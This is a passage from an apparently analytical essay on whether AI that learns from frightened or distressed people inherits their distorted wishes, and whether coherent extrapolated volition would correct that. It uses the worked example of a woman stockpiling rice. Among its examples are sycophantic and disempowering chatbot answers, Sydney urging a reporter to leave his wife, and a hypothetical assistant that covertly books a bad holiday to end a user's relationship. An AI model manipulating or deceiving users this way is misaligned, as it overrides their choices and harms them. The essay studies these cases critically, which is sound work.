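These ratings show an incentive to please people in ways that may harm them. They don't show that distress makes such answers more appealing, because the comparison was between kinds of conversation, not between distressed and calm users having the same conversation. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, so a user might have liked the joke at the start but not the advice at the end. People who rate conversations may also not be typical users.

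Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model favoured disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce up to 32 answers to each, and picked the one that a standard Anthropic reward model scored highest. The share of picked answers that were disempowering stayed roughly the same as the number of candidates increased. It would have risen if the reward model had strongly favoured such answers.

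This is partly reassuring. Anthropic had trained the reward model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it didn't strongly reproduce the pattern in the raw ratings. But it also did little to discourage disempowering answers. The prompts were artificial, and the grading model sometimes graded apparently equivalent answers differently.

### Does the system make people worse?

In 0.048% of conversations in the December sample, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they found signs that users had taken actions out of line with their values. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. The true rates may be higher, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

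These cases are troubling, but there is no comparison group, and someone who already suspects a conspiracy may become more convinced of it without a chatbot. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and signs of vulnerability also became more common. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had changed, whether users had become more willing to confide in it, or whether different people had started leaving ratings.

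Experiments are better at showing cause and effect. Sharma and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues in which a sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. That is a change for the worse, but being stubborn after a quarrel isn't the same as being in an impaired state. Sharma and colleagues also cite two randomised trials of repeated AI use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, which found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being, though a lack of benefit doesn't show harm.

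A system can also distort people's choices further without increasing their distress. In a third film experiment, Agan and colleagues gave some participants a list in random order and others a list ranked by an algorithm that had learned from rushed choices. People tend to start at the top of a list, and participants given the ranked list favoured their own group more.

The researchers saw a similar pattern on Facebook. Among the ten posts US users most wanted to see, 44.7% came from people of their own race. That share was 50.5% among the first ten posts News Feed showed them and 59.9% among the last ten they had liked or commented on. The last figure comes from only 104 users, and Agan and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. But if Facebook trains its next algorithm on those reactions, the algorithm will start from a same-race share of 59.9% instead of 44.7%. Mara's assistant could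 create the same loop by filling her screen with offers on rice, then counting every sack she bought as further evidence that she wanted it.

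## Would extrapolating a person's wishes remove the distortion or preserve it?

Receipts and thumbs-up ratings record what a person chose at the time, while extrapolation is meant to work out what she would want if she were better placed to judge. If it worked, it would remove the fear, so it would matter much less that AI learns from frightened people. Premise 3 of the garbage-in argument is that extrapolation would not remove it, and coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the natural proposal to test that premise on.

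### What CEV asks for

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky describes CEV as what humanity would wish if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up farther together. An AI would model people's minds and predict what they would want after those changes. A person's extrapolated wish should include only the desires she would want it to include. CEV is an initial dynamic, meaning a first procedure that programmers choose and that people's extrapolated wishes can later rewrite or replace.

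Yudkowsky adds three rough measures of how much to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, as when the best forecast is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you had it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. You would readily agree with a short-distance wish, you would need a lot of education and argument before a medium-distance one seemed obvious, and a long-distance one would make no sense to you. If spread and muddle get too high, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

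Within two days, Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of the essay, mainly the rules for turning agreement into action, and wrote that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005. He didn't, but in his later account on Arbital he reserves CEV for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target, and recommends giving the first advanced AI a limited task instead. Nobody can run CEV today, so we can only test it by working through what its clauses would do to someone like Mara.

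### Mara, clause by clause

The "knew more" condition helps only one of the two Maras in the earlier table, the one who overestimates the risk of a shortage. The other already has the odds right, so the same facts change nothing for her.

Most real people are probably somewhere in between. Suppose Mara puts the chance of a shortage at 4%, and the rice would be worth 75 to her if one came. Its insurance value is then 3, which adds to its ordinary value of 1 for a total of 4. Correcting the odds to the true 2% halves the insurance value and lowers the total to 2.5, but she still ranks the rice above a visit to her sister, which is worth 2.

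More knowledge could also move people in the other direction. Mara knows what two years of hunger are like, and most comfortable people don't. In that respect she is better informed than they are, like the woman in labour who has found out how much it hurts. If everyone knew what Mara knows, some people who have never stored food might start.

The second clause mostly helps people find better ways to reach their goals. Yudkowsky's example is someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a much simpler method after another week of thought. Mara might work out that a smaller stock, eaten in order of age, protects her just as well and leaves enough money for the train. This would be a real improvement, and possibly all her sister is hoping for, but Mara would still be keeping the stock out of the same fear.

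"Growing up farther together" means that the extrapolation includes other people's influence. Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate the person you would become alone in a padded cell, and he hopes that company makes people kinder. Over a few years, Mara's sister might well persuade her to change her mind. But if Mara's neighbours all lived through the same shortage, they might agree with her instead.

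Only the remaining clause, about being more the people we wished we were, deals directly with what a person wants to want. If Mara wishes she were less afraid, the AI can extrapolate a less fearful version of her and predict what that version would do with the money. If she doesn't have that wish, none of the clauses gives the AI a reason to extrapolate her as less afraid.

### Why hatred is easier to discount than fear

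The AI has to find a lot in a person's mind before it can set a desire aside. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him. The AI finds that Fred also hopes to be rid of hatred, and it predicts that this hope will deepen over the years, even after he learns that the celestial being of pure energy he wants to become is a myth. Yudkowsky classes this as a medium-distance extrapolation, so today's Fred would need some persuading. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely edited their own minds, we would see Fred's plan as a simple mistake, like choosing the wrong box when looking for a diamond.

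Arbital gives a milder example. Someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes she does it out of kindness. If she saw a printout of her emotions, she would see that she feels a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and she would change her mind.

Both examples work because the person already condemns the emotion. Fred thinks hatred is a bad reason to kill, and the campaigner would be embarrassed to learn she was bitter. Fear is different because most people think it is sometimes the right response to danger, and Mara has been in danger. Suppose she believes she buys rice in bulk because it is cheap, then learns from a printout that she buys it out of dread. She might be mortified, or she might say that of course she is afraid, because she went hungry for two years and the people who weren't afraid beforehand did worse.

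CEV's weak point against the garbage-in argument is that it lets people judge which of their own desires should count. Yudkowsky has the AI settle whether Fred wants a desire to count before it asks what Fred's extrapolated wishes are. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* likewise describes extrapolation as starting from our current decision-making process. So Mara decides whether her own fear should count. She may have better facts and more time to think, but she is still frightened, and her fear will affect her decision.

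Better self-control, another of the improvements, has the same problem. Arbital concedes that it raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. With more self-control, Mara might resist the urge to buy another sack of rice, or the urge to spend the food budget on a train ticket.

The clause is still useful, because many anxious people would love to be rid of their anxiety, and CEV should work well for them. How common that wish is matters a great deal, and the essay offers little evidence on this. Yudkowsky doubts that most people lack any yearning to be better, but he calls his own grounds for this "worthless reasoning". Even someone who wants to be a better person may not think that includes being less fearful.

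### Why not ask a calmer Mara?

Letting a calmer Mara decide whether the fear should count is a specific case of a proposal that Yudkowsky rejects. A reader had suggested that the AI should follow whatever people would want once they were wise enough. But the AI needs some account of wisdom before it can identify a person's wiser self, so it can't get that account from the wiser self. In Yudkowsky's example, if you don't know what the made-up word "flongy" means, it doesn't help to ask how a flongier you would define it.

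He does allow something close to it. The AI can ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, since it can specify those changes without already knowing what wisdom is. It can then extrapolate a self who is wiser by that definition, ask that self for a better definition, and repeat until the answers settle. He compares this to climbing a mountain from the foothills of your current self, with nothing to lift you from above.

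Calmness is easier to define than wisdom. A designer could define it without circularity, using sleep, heart rate or cortisol. But those measurements can't show that the calmer Mara is the better judge of how much food to keep. Somebody has to decide that, and if it isn't Mara, it is probably the designer. Yudkowsky considers a similar proposal in which programmers extrapolate people's compassion and leave out their hatred. He objects that the programmers' preference for compassion came from their own minds, and he would rather the procedure include everybody's capacity to make such judgements. His approach would also give frightened people a say in whether fear is good.

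Short panics are easier because Yudkowsky doesn't want to trust a person's momentary self. But if Mara's fear never goes away, the AI has no calmer version of her to consult, unless she first spends a long time in safety, which might calm her.

Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that you can't forever aim to approximate the person you would become under ideal conditions, and that you have to create yourself actively, often in the present. On this view, how fearful to be is partly a decision Mara has to make, and no amount of extrapolation can make it for her. That is a respectable view, but it leaves her to decide while she is frightened.

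### A toy model of reflection

Two calculations illustrate when repeated reflection removes a distortion and when it keeps one, though nobody's mind works like this. Let x be the share of her spare money, from 0 to 1, that Mara thinks she should spend on visits. Each round of reflection turns x into a new value, x′.

Under the first rule,

x′ = 0.5x + 0.4

she moves halfway towards 0.8 every time. This resembles a question with a discoverable answer, where each new fact brings people closer to it. Under the second rule,

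x′ = 3x² − 2x³

she moves further in whichever direction she was already leaning, like someone who mostly thinks of reasons for what she already believes. Only a person at exactly 0.5 stays in the middle.

Suppose Mara would have started at 0.6 if there had been no shortage, and the shortage has pushed her down to 0.4.

| Rounds of reflection | First rule, from 0.6 | First rule, from 0.4 | Second rule, from 0.6 | Second rule, from 0.4 |
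|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Under the first rule, the effect of the shortage halves each round and soon becomes negligible. Under the second, a gap of 0.2 grows until one version of Mara spends everything on visits and the other spends nothing on them. Both rules start with the same input, so whether the distortion survives depends on the procedure as well as the person.

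Even the second rule doesn't preserve every distortion. If the shortage had pushed Mara from 0.9 to 0.6, she would still have ended at 1, just as she would have without it. The shortage does permanent damage only if it pushes her below 0.5, so a small push from 0.51 to 0.49 does more harm in the end than a large one from 0.9 to 0.6.

The first rule is also less reassuring than it looks, because everybody ends at 0.8 only as a result of the numbers in the formula. If a programmer typed 0.1 instead of 0.4, everybody would end at 0.2, including people who had never experienced a shortage. The procedure would remove Mara's distortion but introduce a new one for the whole population.

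Armstrong, who later worked with Mindermann on the theorem about planners and rewards, made a similar observation about CEV. In a comment under his own post, *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), he suggested looking at how many end points the process has. If there are only a few, the outcome depends more on the process than on the values people started with. Another commenter replied that this needn't be a flaw, since there may be fewer satisfactory places to end up than places to start. Everyone who adds up a bill correctly also gets the same total, but a bill has an independent right answer to check the method against, and nobody has one for how much Mara should care about rice.

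Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting procedures might settle on different final ones, so the programmers' choice could have a huge effect on the future. He says a bird chirping outside their window could too. If several end points are each good by their own standards, he doesn't mind much which one humanity gets. That attitude is reasonable if all of them would be pleasant to live in, but it is harder to share if one of them is a world where people have plenty of food and no visitors.

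### Drifting by acceptable steps

The problems so far start with a frightened person, but Armstrong's post, subtitled "CEVed to death", describes how extrapolation could go wrong even from a decent starting point.

The first Armstrong is the real one, and he wants to be more altruistic. The second therefore makes himself a perfect altruist towards humans and cares more about animals. The third can't see why humans should matter more than animals, so he cares equally about every sentient creature. The fourth notices that sentience is hard to define and extends his concern to all living things. But the line between living and non-living is blurry too, so the fifth values everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. The sixth decides there is beauty in everything. The seventh is appalled that animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks, and concludes that he should destroy all life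 and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

Armstrong claims only that this is possible, not that it is likely, and says he would want his initial values to take priority if there were a large conflict. He also denies that the seventh version's values deserve any credit for having grown out of his own. He writes that torture could probably make him accept any values, and that nobody would think those values had authority just because they were now his.

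Yudkowsky replied in the comments with a dialogue in which he shows an AI the sequence as an example of what CEV should not do. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state a general rule against it. Readers disagreed about which step that was. Some blamed the first, because "more altruism" is too vague to preserve anybody's values, and one blamed the last. Another objected that CEV would make each Armstrong smarter as well as kinder, so the fifth should notice that "value everything worthwhile" is an empty rule. That is a fair reply to this sequence but a weaker general defence, because a cleverer Armstrong could also construct cleverer steps.

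CEV as first described has some protection against this kind of ending. Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier for distant selves to stop something than to start it. If our very distant descendants would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that might justify protecting the cheesecakes we have, but not filling everyone's life with them. Under that rule, the seventh Armstrong's plan to destroy all life should carry very little weight. However, within two days Yudkowsky decided that this rule and others did not necessarily belong in the initial dynamic.

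Mara's case is a problem for Armstrong's remedy of letting initial values win. The remedy protects a decent person from drifting into horrific values, but it also protects whatever fear she starts with. One commenter on the post pointed out that if the AI may never give you values you find objectionable now, a profound racist would stay racist forever. As a compromise, the commenter suggested allowing only two or three steps between a person and her extrapolated self, who would be free to change the limit. Two steps might be enough to correct Mara's beliefs about harvests but too few to undo a fear that took two years to form.

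The remark about torture may also be a reason not to let Mara's present values take priority. If torture could give a man values that have no authority over him, perhaps two years of hunger could do the same to her. The analogy is imperfect because a torturer chooses which values to instil, while no one chooses the values that a famine produces. But anyone who wants initial values to take priority still needs a way to tell which values are really initial.

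The same thread contains a more practical worry. No human brain can hold everything an AI knows, so the AI has to choose what to tell the extrapolated person and in what order. Someone might care more about others after hearing a hundred heartwarming stories, and less after a hundred stories of cruelty. Mara might turn out differently if the AI took her through the history of famines before the figures on grain reserves rather than after. The AI could try both orders and record the disagreement as spread, which would at least be honest about the uncertainty.

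### When most people are frightened

Yudkowsky discusses people whose starting point is too limited for extrapolation to work. They are part of his reason for not having the AI give each individual whatever that individual's extrapolated self wants. The extrapolated wishes of infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease might lack the moral and social complexity to want rescue as the rest of us would understand it. A six-month-old baby, for example, has no ambition to become an adult. Its parents have that ambition for it, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby might give it enormous powers and leave it a baby.

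His solution is to extrapolate everybody together. The majority might then define a range of acceptable starting minds and require any mind outside that range to grow into it, much as a six-year-old would have to grow up before deciding what to become next. He isn't certain that the majority would or should do this, but he wants them to have the option, which a purely individual procedure wouldn't allow.

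This is a large concession to premise 3. If extrapolation works only with what is already in a person, it can preserve that person's limitations, and somebody else has to supply the correction. Mara is not an infant, and many people would be uneasy if a majority placed her outside the range of acceptable minds because of her shopping. But the concession still applies to her, because correcting her wishes also depends on there being enough people who don't share her fear.

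The second rule from the toy model illustrates the risk. Suppose calm people start at 0.7 and frightened people at 0.2, and that growing up together first brings everyone to the group's average. If 10% are frightened, the average is 0.65, and reflection then raises everyone to 1, so the calm majority corrects the frightened minority. If half are frightened, the average is 0.45 and everyone falls to 0, including calm people who would have reached 1 by themselves. The outcome changes when 40% are frightened. The exact figure means nothing, but the example shows that growing up together can spread a distortion as well as remove it. A population that had been through a famine, for instance, might decide that mature adults should be watchful, and require carefree people to become so.

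Yudkowsky's rules for combining wishes might make this worse. They give more weight to wishes held with stronger emotion and less to muddled opposition. Ignoring muddle, a wish held by 10% of people can offset a contrary wish held by 60% if the 10% feel it six times as strongly. Fear is a strong feeling, so fearful wishes could get extra weight. Someone who hates her own anxiety is muddled, which would reduce the weight of her anxious wishes. The fears that people have stopped questioning would have the most influence because they would count in full.

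His argument for optimism about hatred applies only partly to fear. He argues that hatreds tend to cancel out, because Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. Some fears would cancel in the same way, since two neighbouring countries may each want the other disarmed. But the fear of hunger has no opposing side, and the millions of people who share it want much the same thing.

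Research on stress has not found that it pushes everyone in one direction, so a population that is merely tired and worried would probably disagree a lot. Because CEV is meant to act only where people agree, widespread stress alone is unlikely to corrupt the result. That would take a distortion most people share, such as one left by a famine or a war that reached nearly everybody.

Yudkowsky considers a comparable disaster, which he calls a real possibility, in which only 20% of people care about being nice. The other 80% might shut the 20% out of the process or make sure that the 20% grew up selfish too. He refuses to change the procedure to prevent this, because whoever did so would be taking over the world's decision. He does allow for a Last Judge, a person who looks at the outcome and can only approve it or switch it off. If the judge switches it off, the programmers could try again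 from an "idealized generic human" or from an imaginary civilisation in which nearly everyone is kind. They would get about three attempts in all.

An idealised generic human would presumably never have gone hungry, so this fallback would remove Mara's distortion by leaving Mara out. The programmers would also have to decide how much fear a generic human feels, and they might be exhausted themselves. Arbital proposes a narrower fallback that starts from all existing humans but discards any part of their decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. That filter is designed to remove selfishness. It would not remove Mara's fear, because she would happily fill her sister's larder too.

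## How does this worry differ from other objections to coherent extrapolated volition?

Arbital's focus on selfishness is typical of the debate over CEV. Critics and defenders have mostly argued about whether people are cruel, whether they want incompatible things, and whether an improved version of a person has the right to decide for the real one. All of these worries end with an AI doing something terrible on humanity's behalf, so it is easy to confuse them with the garbage-in argument.

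To separate this worry from other objections, we can imagine that everyone the AI consults is calm, healthy and secure, and always has been. Their past matters because Mara is already secure, yet still afraid. The garbage-in argument fails in this world because no hardship has distorted anyone's wishes. Any objection that still holds there is a different one, and relieving people's stress won't answer it.

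### Calm people can be cruel

Yudkowsky's case of a selfish majority doesn't require anyone to be in distress. He imagines that 80% of people don't care about being nice. They are too selfish to vote themselves into hell, but they might pass a rule that lets anyone with computing power do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. Only the other 20% would object, because the rule doesn't harm the majority. Arbital describes a harsher version, in which 90% of people would enjoy ruling over artificial people so much that their enthusiasm would outweigh even a strong objection from everyone else.

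Cruelty need not be selfish either. Many people have sincerely believed that heretics deserve eternal torture, and some of them agonised in their diaries over whether they deserved it themselves. Whether a wish like that would survive extrapolation depends on the reasons behind it. A man who hates outsiders because he thinks they poison wells might stop once he knew that they don't, but a man who thinks punishing unbelievers is good in itself may have made no factual mistake for the AI to correct. His hatred might still fade if he only ever held it to impress his neighbours, but that depends on details of the extrapolation that nobody has specified.

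Some cruelty starts with fear, so a population that had never known war or famine would probably contain less of it. The calm world would therefore reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

Yudkowsky asks people who think humanity is rotten what they are comparing it with. They must have something better in mind, and that picture came from a human brain, so we can look for it there by extrapolating. This reply works well against the claim that everybody is rotten, but it helps the 20% much less, because the majority may not share their picture of something better.

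One reader, Christian Rovner, was uncomfortable that nothing in the procedure rules out such outcomes. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can only learn which rights are inalienable by asking someone, and that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. Besides the Last Judge's off switch, Arbital proposes a check in which the AI also extrapolates the wishes of the project's contributors and uses them to approve or reject the plan, but not to edit it.

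Somebody with a veto could block a moral improvement just because it disgusted them. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that federal law had overruled the states on slavery, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage.

### Conflict inside one person

CEV also requires working out what each person wants, and a single person often wants incompatible things. Kulveit and Hadshar model a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and some way of combining the goals into action. "What a person wants" could then mean what the person ends up choosing, what each part wants, or what a better way of combining the parts would produce.

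In one of their examples, a user asks an AI assistant to choose a nice place for a holiday with a partner. The AI simulates years of the user's internal arguments. It concludes that the user stays with the partner only out of fear of living alone, could get over that fear by staying at Pete's place, and would secretly prefer someone less egoistic. So it books somewhere horrible to cause a fight that will end the relationship.

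This assistant recognizes the fear and corrects for it instead of mistaking it for a preference, but its correction causes the harm. An assistant that treated Mara the same way might order weevil-infested rice to discourage her from stockpiling.

The problem can also arise without fear. In another example, a user asks for help becoming more productive, and the AI makes them stop caring about friends, family, sport and art. Calm and secure people have competing interests too, so this objection would still hold in the calm world.

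What a user wants can be unclear. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. He presumably didn't want to leave her, but Kulveit and Hadshar point out that he probably did want a shocking, memorable story, and he got one.

One possible solution is for the parts to bargain. Critch proved that an AI following a Pareto optimal bargain, in which no part could do better without another doing worse, must over time favour whichever part predicts events best. Suppose one part of Mara puts the chance of a shortage at 30% a year and another puts it at 2%. Each year without a shortage multiplies the calmer part's relative weight by 0.98 / 0.70 = 1.4, so after five such years it is more than five times what it was. A new shortage would multiply the fearful part's relative weight by 0.30 / 0.02 = 15, which cancels about eight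 years without one.

This would gradually reduce Mara's fear without anyone having to call it a distortion. But Kulveit and Hadshar find the approach somewhat cruel, because a part can lose its influence over what matters just for being bad at forecasting. Mara's fearful part might be wrong about harvests and still be right that nobody should risk going hungry.

They think CEV is aimed at the right problem but is far from a definition that an engineer could use. They also think that asking people which of their desires they endorse only moves the conflict up a level, and that there may be many stable ways to resolve it. Charlie Steiner replied in the comments that plenty of those outcomes are good, and that any process with a unique answer must be biased somewhere. Kulveit answered that he was more worried about people not understanding what they had set up. He would expect reasonable results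 from humans who deliberated in a box for thousands of years, but not from a series of ever more powerful language models that each decided how to train the next.

### Values pushed too far

Extrapolation also takes people's values into conditions that nobody has lived in. Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on what can go wrong there. Alexander compares moral systems to train lines that share a stretch of track and then separate. In everyday cases, the systems agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. Taken to extremes, a utilitarian system would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious one would have everyone sing songs of praise in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

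The usual argument about AI is that pursuing slightly wrong values hard enough ends in disaster. Carlsmith points out that this also applies to humans whose values differ slightly from each other's. Yudkowsky thinks that a future spent repeating one perfect experience, or living in machines that simulate a good life, would lose almost all its value, but some of Carlsmith's friends would endorse such a future. Carlsmith calls the idea that reflection would lead everyone to the same values a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

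Nobody in this disagreement needs to be tired or afraid, and a lifetime of comfort wouldn't bring the train lines back together.

Carlsmith doesn't treat the argument as decisive. He expects that a great many people would still create a far better future than an AI that wanted only paperclips. CEV's defenders can also reply that it acts only where people agree, so it doesn't have to follow anyone's values to their extreme conclusions. In Arbital's example, it would stop an AI from turning everyone into paperclips but wouldn't interfere with their choice of pizza toppings. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want emergency first aid from it rather than decisions about their whole future. It may be enough for moral systems to agree on these basics, even if their extreme conclusions differ.

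This reply works only if someone can define extrapolation. Arbital concedes that even "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden, and that programmers might first have to build an AI that understands what they mean, then tell it to carry out CEV. Learning from calmer people would not make those instructions any clearer. The difficulty of defining extrapolation is one reason CEV's defenders don't recommend it for a first advanced AI.

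### When a group's wishes harm one person

Even if extrapolation worked for each individual, the AI would still have to combine billions of results. Thomas Cederborg has pointed out how dangerous this can be. His example is a proposal in which extrapolated people bargain over the future as if in a parliament, and a randomly chosen member becomes dictator if they fail to agree.

Suppose 1% of the members genuinely want to create hell for everyone else. Score heaven at 1, nothing at 0 and hell at −100. For the other 99%, a breakdown in talks is worth

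0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

which is slightly worse than nothing at all. They would therefore do better to give the 1% every resource in the universe in return for not creating hell. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this is more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator rule. He added that anyone who might miss the flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

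Other rules have related weaknesses. An AI might score every outcome for every person from 0, for the worst world it can think up, to 1, for the best, and pick the outcome with the highest total. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a sect that gives 1 to the world its scriptures require and 0 to every other world. The sect gets its way if its world lowers everyone else's score by less than about 0.001 each. A superintelligence can think up unimaginably bad worlds, and on a scale that stretches down to them, a forced conversion might lower a person's score by less than that.

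Calming people wouldn't solve this problem either, because the members of the sect can already be perfectly serene. They win because the rule gives weight to strong preferences, which defenders of CEV see as an advantage in other cases. Arbital's example is animal welfare, where a small group that strongly opposes hurting animals should be able to prevent it, since most other people would gain little from hurting animals.

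An obvious remedy is to give each person control over her own life from the start. Yudkowsky prefers to begin with a collective procedure because it can later hand control to individuals. An individual procedure couldn't later become collective, so any mistake the programmers made in the rules for how individuals interact would be permanent. His argument is reasonable as long as the collective procedure does nothing irreversible before it hands over control.

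### Why should an improved self decide?

Philosophers have long debated ideal-adviser theories, which say that a person's good is whatever a fully informed and rational version of her would want for her. According to a reader's comment on Arbital, one of the philosopher David Sobel's objections is that an adviser who knows what a perfect life is like might find the actual person's life so hopeless by comparison that it recommends death.

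The reader suggests giving the adviser only the knowledge and skills that Mara could gain with enough time and resources. The adviser would then see her as misinformed rather than hopeless, and would know how to improve her situation. Some of the adviser's despair may also come from an ordinary bias, since people tend to feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains. If the adviser's life is worth 100 and Mara's is worth 40, moving from the adviser's life to Mara's is a loss of 60 that feels like a loss of 120 to 150, even though Mara's life is still worth 40.

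Carlsmith raises a more basic objection in *On the limits of idealized values*. He imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its ideal world, where light bounces between tiny machines that compute something he can't understand, and tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. On the theory in question, this being's wishes determine what is valuable for him, so he has no independent truth about value to check its advice against, even though it may just be an alien that started out as Joe Carlsmith.

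Smaller changes raise the same question. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether reading it would inform or brainwash her, and no further fact settles the matter. He concludes that improved selves are only candidate advisers, and that each person has to choose how far to listen to them. One of his friends was distressed that the friend's own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self. None of these examples depends on stress, so this objection applies in the calm world too.

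*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* replies that ideal-adviser theories try to define what is good, while CEV is only a way of finding out what to do and could be useful for that without defining anything. Yudkowsky similarly wrote in 2004 that CEV has no moral authority, that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it, and that it should help people without arguing with them.

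However, Arbital pairs CEV with a theory in which "right" means what a person's extrapolated self would want, and it is hard to accept that theory and still deny CEV any authority. The modest reply also does little to reassure Mara if a superintelligence rearranges her life without claiming any authority to do so. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that theories that base a person's good on her own attitudes need to idealise those attitudes, but in a different way from how most of them do it.

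### More correction or less?

One objection to coherent extrapolated volition is that people's improved selves have no authority over their real ones. If that is right, extrapolation has to stay closer to what people actually want. The worry about a distorted starting point calls for the opposite change, because if an AI learns from frightened people, extrapolation has to move further from what they actually want.

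Yudkowsky's rule for friends is to accept Fred's decision if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. Under the same rule, if Mara has heard the case for buying less rice and still wants it, the shortage continues to affect her choices. An AI that extrapolated her further might predict a Mara who spends the money on trains, but the real Mara might not accept that woman's opinion, or even like her. Yudkowsky thinks humans need the rule because we are bad at extrapolating each other and too fond of interfering, and that a superintelligence calls for different precautions. This reply only helps with doubts about the prediction. Carlsmith's objection would apply even if the prediction were perfect, because the real Mara would still have to decide how much a calmer Mara's wishes should count.

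The two sides can agree about someone who wants to be rid of her anxiety, but they disagree about someone like Mara if she endorses the preference that hardship gave her.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes a possible compromise in which the AI simulates several versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths, and has some of them vote and trade in a parliament. Mara's parliament could include versions from before the shortage, so the outcome would not depend entirely on the shortage. But a designer would still have to choose how many seats each period of her life gets. If two-thirds went to versions from after the shortage, the outcome could still reflect the fear.

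Of the objections in the table, only the garbage-in argument depends entirely on hardship.

| Objection | Step | Would lifelong calm and security cure it? | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship distorts people's wishes (garbage in) | Input | Yes | Many anxious people want to be less afraid, so extrapolation can correct their wishes on their own terms |
| Some people are sincerely cruel | Input | Only where the cruelty comes from fear or hardship | The programmers can refuse to run the result |
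| People disagree with themselves | Finding one person's wishes | No | Several ways of resolving the conflict may be good |
| Values diverge in extreme conditions | Extrapolation | No | Act only where people agree |
| Nobody has specified the procedure | Extrapolation | No | Don't use CEV for a first advanced AI |
| A group's wishes can harm individuals | Combining people's wishes | No | Avoid rules that reward threats, and let the group hand control back to individuals |
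| An improved self has no authority over the real one | Acting on the result | No | CEV can help people without defining what is good |

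## Who decides that a preference formed in hardship is distorted?

Mara says she knows the shortage is over and wants a full larder anyway. Anyone who overrules her needs a standard for telling a distorted preference from an unusual one. Philosophers and economists have proposed several standards, which lead to different conclusions about her. These standards also apply differently to her wish for a full larder and her lack of interest in visiting her sister, which may have begun when she couldn't afford to travel.

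### Correcting the facts

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi distinguishes a person's actual preferences from their informed preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works better than medicine A. Ron's informed preference is for A, and Harsanyi thinks welfare economics and ethics should use informed preferences.

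This standard, like the "knew more" condition in coherent extrapolated volition, corrects Mara if she overestimates the risk of a shortage, but not if she estimates it correctly.

Harsanyi adds that a preference must be genuine, so he sets aside those that come from self-deception or compulsion, such as the urge to wash one's hands constantly for no obvious reason. Mara's shopping could be a compulsion too, and Harsanyi's discussion of drug addiction suggests how to tell. If an addict decides after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, and seeks medical help, then quitting is his real preference even if he keeps giving in. Harsanyi also accepts the decision of an addict who thinks just as carefully and chooses to carry on. So if Mara asks a doctor to help her stop buying rice, the buying is probably a compulsion, but if she has thought it over and wants the rice, Harsanyi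 would have to respect her wish.

His account of learning also suggests how a fear can outlast its cause. People tend to repeat what worked before, even in situations that only resemble the original. They may also dislike a stranger whose accent reminds them of a bad teacher. Buying food at every opportunity worked for Mara during the shortage, so she may still do it in a well-stocked shop.

But a similar process produces preferences that nobody would want to correct. Harsanyi describes an engineering student who first studies mathematics because it is useful and later comes to love it. Mara may have started storing food to survive and may now enjoy the sight of full shelves. Harsanyi thinks such changes can make a life more satisfying, but can also lead people to put money or fitness ahead of things they would value more if they were better informed. We can't tell from how Mara learned to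 store food which of these has happened to her.

*von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice* (Heath, 1988) describes Harsanyi's theory of justice as excluding more, leaving out decisions that seem to result from rashness, strong excitement or anything else that might hinder rational choice. Heath objects that this makes the theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. The exclusion is fairly harmless for someone in a brief panic, who will soon be calm enough for her preferences to count, but it could remove every opinion about food held by someone whose fear never lifts.

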